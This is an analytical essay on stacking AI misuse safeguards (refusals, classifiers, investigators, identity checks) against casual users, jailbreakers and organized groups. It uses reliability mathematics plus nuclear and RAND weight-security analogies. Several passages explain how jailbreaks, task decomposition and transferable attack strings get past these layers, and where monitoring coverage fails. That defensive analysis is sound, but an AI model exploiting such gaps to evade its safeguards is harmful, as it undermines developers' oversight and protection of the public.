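# Assigning different AI safeguard layers to different classes of attacker

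## Safeguard layers, attacker classes and shared failures

Companies that offer large AI models to the public have to deal with misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm against the developer's wishes. The standard worries are help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. No single safeguard stops every attempt, so developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with separate models, employ investigators to study suspicious accounts, and check the identity of customers who want looser restrictions. Each measure is a safeguard layer, and together the layers form a stack.

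A developer can design every safeguard layer to stop the same assumed kind of attacker, or design each layer to stop a different kind. With the second approach, a wrong assumption about one attacker undermines only one layer. But if each layer works only against its own kind of attacker, every attacker has only one layer to beat.

### What each layer observes and when it acts

Refusal training takes place before release and takes effect whenever any user makes a request. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of training data for it: demonstrations of a harmless response, which the model learns to imitate, and pairs of responses labelled to show that the harmless one is better. When the model responds to a request, it normally has access only to the current conversation, not to what the same person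 asked last week. The training may also be shallow. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of its effect comes from changing the first few tokens (word fragments) of a response, which would make it easier to defeat with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

A classifier is a separate model that checks prompts, answers or whole conversations as they happen and flags or blocks the harmful ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its report on mitigations that a custom-trained classifier can check an answer as the model generates it, so the system can intervene partway through. The system can also intervene without blocking the answer. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model toward a safer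 answer.

Account-level investigation uses a longer record. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can reveal behaviour that looks like a violation only in aggregate, such as an automated influence operation. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with typical usage, check it against outside threat data, and monitor forums where attackers gather. An investigation can lead to a warning or a ban, but often only after the model has given its answers, and human review is slow. The Frontier Model Forum thinks human reviewers may nonetheless be harder to exploit than automated systems, particularly in ambiguous cases.

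Under trusted access, the developer checks a customer's identity and purpose before loosening restrictions. The Forum gives the example of a verified medical researcher who gets a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens in order to work on vaccines. Shah and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks from banking: government identity documents, lists of known terrorists, and a review of the customer's past queries.

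The identity check protects more if verified users get a separate version of the model, because an outsider cannot reach that version by clever prompting. If everyone uses the same model and verification only turns off some refusals and filters, nothing else restricts unverified users, so a jailbreak that gets past those refusals and filters also bypasses the identity check.

### Three attacker classes

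An attacker class is a group of would-be misusers alike in skill, resources and persistence. Three classes will do for the argument.

A casual user asks outright for something harmful, perhaps tries a jailbreak copied from a forum, and soon gives up. A persistent jailbreaker has the skill and time to keep trying variations, and would most like to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of evading the safeguards that works for most questions in a domain. An organized group, such as a criminal network or an intelligence service, has money, staff, many accounts and an operation to carry out. It may not need a jailbreak, because its members can send dual-use requests, which are as useful for legitimate work as for an attack, and combine the answers themselves.

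People can move between these classes. If a jailbreaker posts a working method online, casual users can use it too, at least until the developer finds a fix.

A coverage table shows how well each safeguard layer stops each class of attacker. In a numerical table, each cell gives a miss rate, the probability that the layer fails to stop that class. The table here uses words instead, and its entries are judgements based on each layer's known limits, not measurements.

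| Attacker class | Refusal training | Classifiers | Account-level investigation | Trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Strong: the request is open and the user gives up | Strong, including against familiar jailbreaks | Weak: one or two requests leave little history | Strong: the user has no credentials to offer |
| Persistent jailbreaker | Weak: repeated attempts tend to find a gap | Moderate: the attacker has to get past two models at once | Fairly strong: failed attempts pile up on the account | Strong for a separate model version; otherwise no better than the refusals and classifiers |
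| Organized group | Weak: harmless-looking pieces give the model little reason to refuse | Weak to moderate, for the same reason | Moderate: the pattern may show across requests, but often late | Moderate: the group can steal, buy or fake an identity |

Some evidence supports the jailbreaker's row. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The figure, which the update credits to work by Zou and colleagues that Anthropic had cited, covers prompt injection (inputs designed to circumvent safeguards) on models released up to July 2025. It is only a rough guide to how much persistence helps an attacker.

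Against the organized group, the main weakness of safeguards is that they can miss decomposition, where an attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests. The 2026 edition of the same report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with car theft. The attacker asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch. Neither question is alarming on its own. An investigator who saw both conversations might recognize the purpose, provided that both came from one account. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers built by prompting a language model are prone to this evasion, whether the attacker splits the task into benign steps or spreads it over several accounts. Shah and colleagues recall that bank customers similarly split transactions over days or across accounts to stay under a $10,000 reporting threshold,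 and that lawmakers responded by making the splitting itself an offence. An AI developer can likewise treat evasion of monitoring as grounds for a ban, though it has to detect the evasion first.

### Defence in depth and common-mode failure

In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence", arranged so that if one fails, others still work. They compare the layers to a row of slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes but the next slice covers them. They also give the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing cut infections substantially in combination, though none is fully effective alone.

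That definition depends heavily on the layers being independent. Two layers that fail against the same attacks protect little better than one. Even a stack with many layers can be exposed to common-mode failure, in which several layers fail at once from one shared cause. Claims about how independent AI safeguards are have been modest, and they give weak grounds for relying on a stack. Shah and colleagues write that techniques for detecting misuse have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes" and should therefore work better together, but that the research they discuss on combining them had not quantified the benefit.

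Safeguard layers can fail together when they are designed with the same attacker in mind. Suppose that a developer's staff write the refusal examples, the classifier's training data and the account alerts while all picturing someone who types out a harmful question. An organized group that asks for harmless-looking pieces gets its answers from the model and passes the classifier. It also escapes investigation if investigators open a case only when the classifier raises a flag. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) describes output guardrails in general as relying on harm being visible in individual prompts or responses, although an AI agent can do harm through a sequence of actions that each look innocent. Testers can make the same mistake. Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the red team, the people who attack the system to test it, separate from those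 who build the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

Layers can also share a definition of harm. Anthropic has one usage policy, and the findings of its expert stress tests feed into policy, training and detection. This consistency helps legitimate users, who would be confused if the model and the classifier followed different rules. But if the policy overlooks a dangerous technique, the refusal training may contain no examples of it, the classifier may have no label for it, and the investigators have no rule to enforce. A fourth layer that applied the same policy would not fix the omission.

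Safeguard layers may also fail together because they share an underlying model. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, some prompted and some fine-tuned, and the Frontier Model Forum says that a classifier can be another instance of the model it screens. A request in a language that was rare in the training data may get past the model's refusals because the model saw few such examples, and a classifier derived from the same model could have the same gap. Shah and colleagues describe an automated search for strings of text that jailbreak a model when an attacker appends them to a request, and strings found using only open-source models also worked on closed ones. An attack that transfers between separately built models could plausibly transfer between related ones, but this doesn't prove that a classifier and the model it screens fail together. The classifier has a different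 job and often its own training, so a developer would have to measure how much weakness each pair shares.

Assigning layers to different attackers addresses only one of these causes, the layers' shared assumption about who the attacker is. However carefully a developer does this, all the layers could still depend on the same policy and the same model.

### Three ways to arrange the stack

A developer that uses refusal training, classifiers and account-level investigation could tune all three against persistent jailbreakers. Those attackers would then face several effective layers, as long as the developer had understood correctly how jailbreakers operate. But an organized group that never uses a jailbreak might face no effective layer.

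In a one-layer-per-class stack, each layer works against one attacker class and hardly at all against the others. Refusals stop casual users, classifiers stop jailbreakers, and investigators stop organized groups. In a nested stack, a layer built for a stronger class also works against the weaker ones. Classifiers that can stop jailbreakers also stop casual users, and investigation catches all three classes.

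Deliberately assigning safeguard layers to different classes of attacker lets a developer tune each layer for its class. Every safeguard trades missed attacks against false alarms, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that systems set to catch more harm often refuse harmless questions too. If refusals only have to stop casual users, the developer can make them less strict and refuse fewer doctors and security engineers whose legitimate questions sound suspicious. Assignment also keeps the whole system from depending on one guess about the attacker. If the developer has misjudged how jailbreakers work, the investigators looking for organized groups have not necessarily made the same error. Finally, human review and identity checks take money and time and reduce privacy, so it makes sense to reserve them for the accounts and capabilities that need them. Shah and colleagues describe a version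 of this sorting that saves compute, in which a small model monitors all prompts and passes the uncertain few to a larger one.

The objection to assigning each layer to a different class of attacker is that it can gain independence between layers by giving up overlap, and defence in depth requires both. In a pure one-layer-per-class stack, a casual user who gets past the refusals faces no other effective safeguard, because the classifier hardly works against casual users and nobody is investigating them. The same is true of the other classes, so each attacker faces only one effective layer even though the stack has three. How much protection is lost depends on the layers' miss rates and how they combine.

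Nesting answers the objection for some attackers but not others. In the three-layer example, three layers work against the casual user, two against the jailbreaker and one against the organized group. The organized group is the most dangerous class, and it faces no more working layers than it did in the stack with one layer per class. Strengthening the defense against organized groups requires another layer that works against them, and trusted access is the obvious candidate.

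Nesting also conflicts with limiting expensive checks to some users. If investigators look only at suspected organized groups, that layer no longer covers casual users, regardless of what investigators could have found. Software can partly make up for this by summarizing everyone's activity so that people read only the few worrying cases, but a casual user who asks one harmful question will rarely look worrying enough to be reviewed.

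No developer appears to have published a design that assigns exactly one safeguard layer to each class of attacker. The published descriptions show partial assignment with considerable overlap. The Frontier Model Forum lists threat actors' capabilities among the factors that influence a developer's choice of safeguards, but it also says that developers typically use several safeguards as complementary layers. Anthropic has a threat-intelligence operation that looks for adversarial use its other detection systems might miss. This comes close to a layer reserved for capable attackers, but Anthropic's refusals and classifiers also apply to those attackers.

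The closest thing to a published coverage table is *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which suggests that coverage is nested, with the mechanisms that are adequate against stronger attackers also adequate against weaker ones. It rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use against adversaries of low, medium and high capability. Against a malicious user, it rates thirteen as adequate at low capability, six at medium and three at high. These totals don't show whether the three are among the six, but the individual profiles Ansari describes fit that pattern. Output filtering is adequate only at low capability, monitoring of the model's written reasoning is adequate up to medium, and cryptographic signing of the model's tool calls is adequate at all three levels.

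One author assigned these ratings. A second rater checked a sample of his readiness scores, which don't measure which attackers a mechanism stops. The list also includes mechanisms, such as energy monitoring, that have little to do with stopping misusers. Even the three mechanisms rated as effective against the strongest users may protect less than the ratings suggest, since an intelligence service that cannot forge a signature can still ask for malware.

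## The mathematics of layers that fail against different attackers

The usual argument for stacking safeguards is that their miss rates multiply. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the general rule that an attack's chance of getting past every layer is the product of the layers' miss rates, as long as the layers fail independently. If they don't, the product needs a correction.

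Assigning layers to different attacker classes deliberately breaks that condition, because layers built for different attackers will miss different attackers. The necessary correction comes from software engineering in the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each one.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few ordinary programs together make a very reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

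Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and checked the output against a reference program that had been through several million tests.

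Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 126 joint failures, a figure that follows from the test statistic in the paper. The actual number was about ten times that. Using versions from two universities didn't help much, because the shared faults appeared in versions from both.

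The students hadn't copied from each other, but they found the same parts of the problem hard and made similar mistakes there. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

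Knight and Leveson had tested one small application, and they concluded only that redundancy might improve reliability less than the independence calculation predicted. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures. By the time Littlewood, Popov and Strigini published their review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), the field accepted that diverse versions improve reliability somewhat, but that nobody can assume they fail independently.

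Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work doesn't produce independent failures. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Hard inputs have a high θ and easy ones a low θ. Two programmers working separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over inputs gives

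P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of how much θ differs between inputs. The term (E[θ])² is the independence prediction. Variance is never negative, so on average two separately written programs do no better than that prediction, and they only match it if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would give two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, because a tail on one coin is evidence that the condition favours tails. The independence calculation can be off by a much larger factor when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical cases, five versions with a majority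 vote cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, but assuming independence would have predicted an improvement of more than a hundred thousandfold.

### Making versions fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee treated all programmers as draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, instead modeled teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method then has its own pattern of hard inputs. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model is replaced by a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. This covariance can be negative, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

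Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended the model to hardware and suspected that negatively correlated failures "may be very rare" in practice. His example uses invented failure data for two types of component, A and B. A pair of As fails together 9.1% of the time, a pair of Bs 7.6%, and a mixed pair 6.6%. Mixing helps, but the mixed pair still fails more often than the 2.9% predicted by multiplying the two types' average failure rates.

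Littlewood could not rely on a negative covariance because engineers rarely know in advance which conditions will make a component fail. An engineer who does know can choose a second component that is strong where the first is weak.

### From hard inputs to attacker classes

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applied these results to computer security, using the example of two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. Some attacks are hard for a detector to spot, just as some inputs are hard for a program to process, so the same equations apply. Buying the two detectors with the best individual scores may be a mistake, since both could miss the same attacks.

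"Tailored diversity" means choosing defences according to their known strengths and weaknesses, so that each layer is especially strong against whatever is most likely to get through the others. Assigning safeguard layers to attacker classes is a version of this.

Suppose attempts to misuse a model come from several classes, and class i makes up a proportion p(i) of them. Layer 1 misses a proportion f₁(i) of that class's attempts, and layer 2 misses f₂(i). Assume that within a single class the two layers' misses are independent. Both layers then miss an attempt from class i with probability f₁(i) × f₂(i). Weighting each class by its share of attempts and adding up gives the average of the product, E[f₁f₂]. The covariance is by definition the gap between the average of a product and the product of the averages:

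Cov(f₁, f₂) = E[f₁f₂] − E[f₁]E[f₂]

Rearranging gives the result:

P(both miss) = E[f₁]E[f₂] + Cov(f₁, f₂)

The first term is the product of the two layers' overall miss rates, and the covariance corrects it. When the layers are weak against the same classes of attacker, the covariance is positive and the stack is weaker than the product suggests. When one layer is strong where the other is weak, the covariance is negative and the stack is stronger. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the covariance can be larger than the product, and in some software experiments it was much larger.

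### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Casual users make 90% of attempts, persistent jailbreakers 9% and organized groups 1%. A layer misses 5% of attempts from each class it targets and all attempts from other classes.

The first example has two layers, refusals that target casual users and a classifier that targets jailbreakers. Over all attempts, refusals miss 14.5% and the classifier misses 91.45%, because most attempts come from people the classifier doesn't target. If the misses were independent, 13.3% of attempts would get past both layers, but only 5.95% do. The difference, about −7.3 percentage points, is the covariance between the two layers' misses.

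The covariance is negative because refusals do better than their average against casual users and worse against jailbreakers, while the classifier does the opposite. Both layers miss organized groups entirely, which makes the covariance slightly less negative, but these groups make too few attempts to change its sign.

The same calculation works for a third layer, investigators who target organized groups, if the first two layers are treated as one. The table compares three arrangements of the three layers. In the nested stack, refusals target casual users, the classifier targets casual users and jailbreakers, and investigators target everyone.

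| Stack | Casual users who get through | Jailbreakers who get through | Organized groups that get through | All attempts | Prediction from multiplying average miss rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers target casual users | 0.0125% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 0.3% |
| One layer per class | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5.0% | 13.1% |
| Nested | 0.0125% | 0.25% | 5% | 0.084% | 0.043% |

The stack in which every layer targets casual users lets through far more attempts than multiplying the layers' failure rates would suggest. Each of its three layers stops 85.5% of attempts, so multiplication gives a failure rate of about 3 in 1,000. The actual rate is 100 in 1,000, and nearly all of those attempts come from the two more dangerous classes of attacker.

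The one-layer-per-class stack fails 5% of the time, while multiplying its layers' individual failure rates predicts 13.1%. In software diversity terms, its failures are better than independent. But the stack has no redundancy, because only one layer works against each attacker.

So a negative covariance is a poor guide to how well a stack protects. The nested stack's failures are positively correlated, and it lets through about twice as many attempts as multiplying the layers' average miss rates predicts, but that is still only a sixtieth as many as the one-layer-per-class stack lets through. Making the classifier useless against casual users and the investigators useless against everyone except organized groups would turn the nested stack into the one-layer-per-class stack. The covariance would become negative, but the protection would be far worse. Lowering the covariance helps only if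 the layers' average miss rates stay the same.

Organized groups get through 5% of the time in both stacks, because nesting adds no second layer against them.

### How much depends on independence within a class

The formula assumes that two layers miss attacks independently within each class of attacker. This assumption matters a lot for the nested stack but hardly at all for the one-layer-per-class stack.

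Littlewood and Strigini give a bound that holds even if layers don't miss independently: within each class, two layers together can't miss more than the better one misses alone. In the one-layer-per-class stack, the better layer misses 5% of attempts and the others miss all of them, so 5% get through whether or not the misses are related. In the nested stack, 5% is only the upper limit. If refusals, the classifier and the investigators miss independently, 0.0125% of casual users' attempts get through. If all three miss the same 5%, then 5% get through, and the nested stack is no better than the one-layer-per-class stack.

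The truth probably lies in between, since a model and a classifier derived from it may share some gaps, such as a language that both handle badly. Littlewood and Strigini's remedy is to divide attacks into smaller groups until the difficulty within each group is nearly constant. For example, a developer could group jailbreakers by language and measure each layer on each group. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences on one open-weight model. Every measurable pair of defences tended to fail together, but most of the association disappeared when the testers grouped attacks by difficulty.

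That gives some support for modelling AI safeguards in this way, though a result from one model against one attacker is weak evidence. It may also be hard to get much more evidence about the best safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that a safeguard that almost never fails in testing produces too few failures to show whether they coincide with another layer's. This was already a problem with a guard model that blocked 96% of attacks.

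### Shared faults and cases nobody opens

So far, every layer in the example has worked as designed. Now suppose a common-mode failure, such as a gap in the usage policy, disables the whole stack for 1% of attempts.

The nested stack now lets through that 1% plus 0.084% of the remaining 99%, or about 1.08% in total, nearly thirteen times as much as before. The one-layer-per-class stack goes from 5% to 5.95%. Nesting is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from a factor of sixty to about five and a half. The rare shared fault now accounts for most of the successful attempts, and would account for a larger proportion if the stack were otherwise better. Adding another layer with the same fault would hardly reduce the total.

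A different problem affects the investigators. The example assumes that they look at every organized group, but investigators can only stop a group if somebody opens a case. If they open cases on 60% of organized attackers and miss 5% of those, the proportion that gets through is

0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100% = 43%

The investigators' skill now matters very little. Even if they never made a mistake on an open case, 40% of organized attackers would still get through. Opening cases on 80% of these attackers instead of 60% would cut the share who get through to 24%. The 60% is invented, like the other numbers, and records of the accounts that developers have banned are a natural place to look for evidence about it.

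Most of this would not show in the overall total. In the nested stack without the shared fault, the share of all attempts that get through rises from 0.084% to 0.46%, which still looks excellent. Organized groups make only 1% of attempts, so a developer that reports a single success rate for its safeguards could fail to stop almost half of these groups' attempts without that rate changing much. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by category of attack for a similar reason.

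### Counting harm instead of attempts

A successful organized group can do far more damage than a casual user, so the share of attempts that get through is the wrong total to minimize. Multiplying each class's contribution by the harm of a success gives an expected harm per attempt:

Expected harm = sum over classes of (share of attempts × miss rate of the whole stack × harm of a success)

Suppose a success by a casual user does 1 unit of harm, by a jailbreaker 10 and by an organized group 1,000. These weights are invented too. The expected harm per attempt is then 0.59 units for the one-layer-per-class stack and 0.50 for the nested stack. Nesting cuts successful attempts by a factor of sixty but expected harm by only 15%, because organized groups account for nearly all of the remaining harm and nesting doesn't affect them. If a success by an organized group did 100 units of harm, the reduction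 would be 63%. The value of nesting therefore depends heavily on a judgement about how much harm a success by the worst attackers would do.

That judgement is also the hardest to base on data. Littlewood and Strigini write that vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data, while one-off attacks by hostile governments are nearly impossible to extrapolate from past cases. A developer can estimate fairly well how often casual users get past refusals, but it has to guess how many organized groups there are, how often they get through and how much damage they do. The expected harm depends mostly on those guesses.

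### When attackers choose the route

The shares of 90%, 9% and 1% can change because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, attackers control the mix of attacks. They add that once intruders find a hole, they may use it intensively until somebody fixes it. A shared fault that affects 1% of attempts today could affect most of them next week if somebody publishes it.

In the extreme case, any attacker can freely use any class's methods. Every attacker then takes the route with the highest miss rate, so the overall miss rate is the maximum across classes instead of the average. For the nested stack that maximum is 5%, the rate for organized groups. The one-layer-per-class stack also lets through 5%. The nested stack's advantage came entirely from attackers who could not or would not behave like an organized group. If investigators open cases on only 60% of organized groups, the maximum is 43% for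 both stacks.

Real attackers can't switch so easily, because an organized group's methods take money and skill. But if even one casual attempt in ten switched to those methods and faced the same defences as the organized groups, the nested stack would let through 0.53% of all attempts instead of 0.084%. A developer can slow this shift by making the organized groups' methods harder to copy, which is a reason to measure how much money and skill evasion takes as well as how often it works.

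Redundancy can help a lot against one route of attack and hardly at all against another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an attacker who wants to break into several servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the effort grows with the number of servers. If they all run software with the same back door, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one, so an attacker who can choose between these routes will look for the back door.

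### Many weak layers or one strong one

Several mediocre defences may be a bad investment if attackers can choose their route. In the forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that a capable enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. A commenter, Chris Leong, compared such layers to a line of six children standing in front of a tank. However many consumer firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls a defender installs, they won't stop a state that has a stock of undisclosed software flaws. OscarD thinks a defender with a limited budget would do better to build one highly secure layer.

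In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and the single technique is a tenth as likely to fail.

Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how often something defeats all ten techniques at once. Suppose they share one flaw and otherwise fail independently. The chance that all ten fail is then almost exactly the chance of hitting that flaw, since the other ways of failing together are very unlikely. The ten weak techniques beat the strong one if fewer than about 1% of attempts hit the shared flaw. It isn't safe to assume that a real stack meets that standard, and adding an eleventh technique with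 the same flaw wouldn't help.

OscarD accepts that weak layers can be very useful if their failures are uncorrelated, and that a failed layer may still delay the attacker or raise an alarm. Another commenter on the post, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add barriers because even a great barrier can fail, never as an excuse to make each one weaker. OscarD answered that money spent on one layer is not available for another. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the money should go to the strongest layer. Dung and Mai argue that techniques whose failures differ from the rest are disproportionately valuable, and that researchers should often prefer them to more reliable techniques that fail when the others do.

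The organized groups in the worked example show when this is true. Investigators miss 5% of the groups they look at, and refusals and the classifier miss every group, so more layers of those two kinds would not stop any more groups. The developer could spend its money on halving the investigators' miss rate or on adding an identity check that independently stops only half of organized groups. If investigators look at every group, 2.5% get through either way. If they open cases on only 60% of groups, better investigators cut the proportion that gets through from 43% to 41.5%, while the identity check cuts it to 21.5%, because it also applies to the groups that investigators never look at.

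## Nuclear plants and AI model weights: protection levels defined by attacker

A developer deciding how much to spend on defending against organized groups has to guess how capable those groups are. Nuclear regulators have the same problem with terrorists. They first describe the attacker, then require a defence that can beat that attacker, and they also state which attackers the defence doesn't have to beat. In 2024 RAND, an American research organization, proposed something similar for an AI model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which hold its abilities.

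Keeping out intruders is a different job from stopping customers who misuse a model, but intruders who steal the weights can bypass the safeguards meant for customers. They can run the model without a classifier or an account that could be banned, and can probably train the refusals away.

### The attacker a nuclear plant must defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, uses a general description of possible attackers called the design basis threat. A plant's physical protection must defend against these attackers "with high assurance", according to the NRC's answers to common questions. The threat has been in NRC regulations since 1979. It has two versions, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for theft of weapons-usable material. The NRC (2007) generally applies the sabotage version to power reactors and the most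 sensitive fuel plants, and the theft version only to those fuel plants.

The wording is in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The online edition, eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who have military training, know which equipment to target, and are willing to kill or be killed. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives. The plant's operator has to be ready for them to arrive as one group at one entrance, as several groups at several entrances, or as scattered individuals. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fighting. The operator also has to plan for an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyberattack.

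A nuclear plant's design basis threat describes the strongest attacker the operator must defeat. A lone trespasser meets the same guards and barriers, so a single level of protection covers weaker attackers too.

The public text gives no numbers for the size of the squad or the bomb. In the record of its *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements*, the NRC noted that assessments related to the rule contain classified information. It also wanted the same threat to apply to all comparable facilities. This makes plants easier to compare, but if the NRC has underestimated attackers, every comparable plant could have the same gap, a common-mode failure.

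A nuclear plant's operator can be responsible for defeating an attacker even when outside forces do the fighting. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations, 10 CFR 73.100 allows a plant to rely on police or other outside armed responders to stop attackers up to and including the design basis threat. The plant must then delay the attackers long enough for the responders to stop them, give the responders information about the site, and make training available to them. It must also describe their role in enough detail for the NRC to judge the plan.

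### Enemies of the United States

A second rule limits what operators have to defend against. Under the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, 10 CFR 50.13, an applicant for a licence to build and run a nuclear facility doesn't have to provide design features or other measures "for the specific purpose" of protecting it against attacks by an enemy of the United States. The rule dates from 1967 and defines the enemy as "a foreign government or other person", according to the full text in CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* repeats the exclusion for a newer type of licence.

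The phrase "for the specific purpose" matters because a wall built to stop terrorists will also slow down soldiers. An enemy of the United States still faces the operator's defences, but the operator doesn't have to add to them for that enemy or show that they would hold.

Together the two rules make the operator responsible for some attackers and, by implication, the state responsible for others. But the design basis threat is defined by what attackers can do, while the exclusion depends on whose side they are on. A squad of foreign-backed gunmen could match the design basis threat and also count as an enemy of the United States. A domestic group with heavier weapons than the design basis threat includes might fit neither description. Guards can't check an attacker's allegiance, so the only workable plan is to prepare for a given level of force, whoever uses it.

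The September 2001 hijackers were hard to place on either side of this boundary. They were foreign and willing to die, but didn't belong to any country's armed forces. The NRC responded by requiring more of operators, through orders issued to existing licensees on April 29, 2003. NRC (2005) then proposed making those requirements general and redefining the level of security that counted as adequate. The final rule followed in March 2007, five and a half years after the attacks. A written description of the threat lets everyone see what the defence assumes, but revising it can take a long time.

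The current list includes land vehicles and boats but not aircraft. The NRC dealt with aircraft partly through a separate rule in March 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014), that rule required reactors to have procedures for responding to specific aircraft threats and included strategies for limiting fires. So the design basis threat doesn't require a plant to stop an airliner. Preventing the crash is left to others, but the operator has to prepare to limit the damage.

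### Five attackers and five security levels

Nuclear plant security divides attackers into two groups, those the operator must defeat and those it need not. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) instead sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, a single scale that combines money, skill, staff and existing access. Each category has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that category.

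RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including cracking passwords, bribing staff and military takeover. For each method, experts rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each category of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. The researchers generally assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the method it was meant to stop. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so a developer only needs specific defences against them at SL4 and above. The researchers adjusted the lists through further consultation.

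| Attacker | Level | Where the developer keeps the weights | Independent security layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, and hackers attacking at random | SL1 | Mainly with standard cloud providers, encrypted | None specified |
| Professionals making opportunistic attacks | SL2 | Only on servers, never on laptops | None specified |
| Crime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | In a few centrally managed places | Two |
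| Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | In isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Four |
| The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | On a completely isolated network, except for production use | Eight |

Each category of attacker is defined as having all the capabilities of the ones below it, and each level from SL2 up requires every control from the levels below. For example, SL1 requires staff with sensitive access to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. SL2 requires a physical security key for anyone working with the weights, and SL3 adds approval by at least two people for changes to sensitive code. Similarly, SL1 requires at least 128-bit encryption, SL2 requires 256-bit encryption for stored weights, and SL4 adds confidential computing,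 which protects the weights while the model is running.

A longer list of controls doesn't always mean more layers, though. Moving from 128-bit to 256-bit encryption strengthens one layer without adding another, so RAND's separate requirement for independent layers matters. RAND requires four at SL4 because states have large stocks of zero-days, software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, and so may already have a way through any one layer.

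The nested stack in the earlier calculation had only one layer that worked against the strongest attackers. RAND avoids this by requiring more layers as the attacker gets stronger. If the eight layers at SL5 failed independently and each stopped only half of a state's operations (an invented figure), one operation in 256 would get through.

The weak point is again the assumption that the layers are independent. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be separate routes to the weights, so spending more against one doesn't make up for a gap in another. If a developer protects its main copy with eight layers but keeps a less secure copy elsewhere, a thief can take that one instead.

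### Insiders inside and outside the levels

Although the levels are nested, the controls within a level don't all work against the same attackers. RAND puts insiders in the third category, alongside crime syndicates, because defending against either group takes a similar investment. But the measures needed for the two only partly overlap, so SL3 includes both sets. A firewall does little to stop an employee who is already behind it, but controls on employees also stop outsiders who have stolen an employee's login or taken over a work device.

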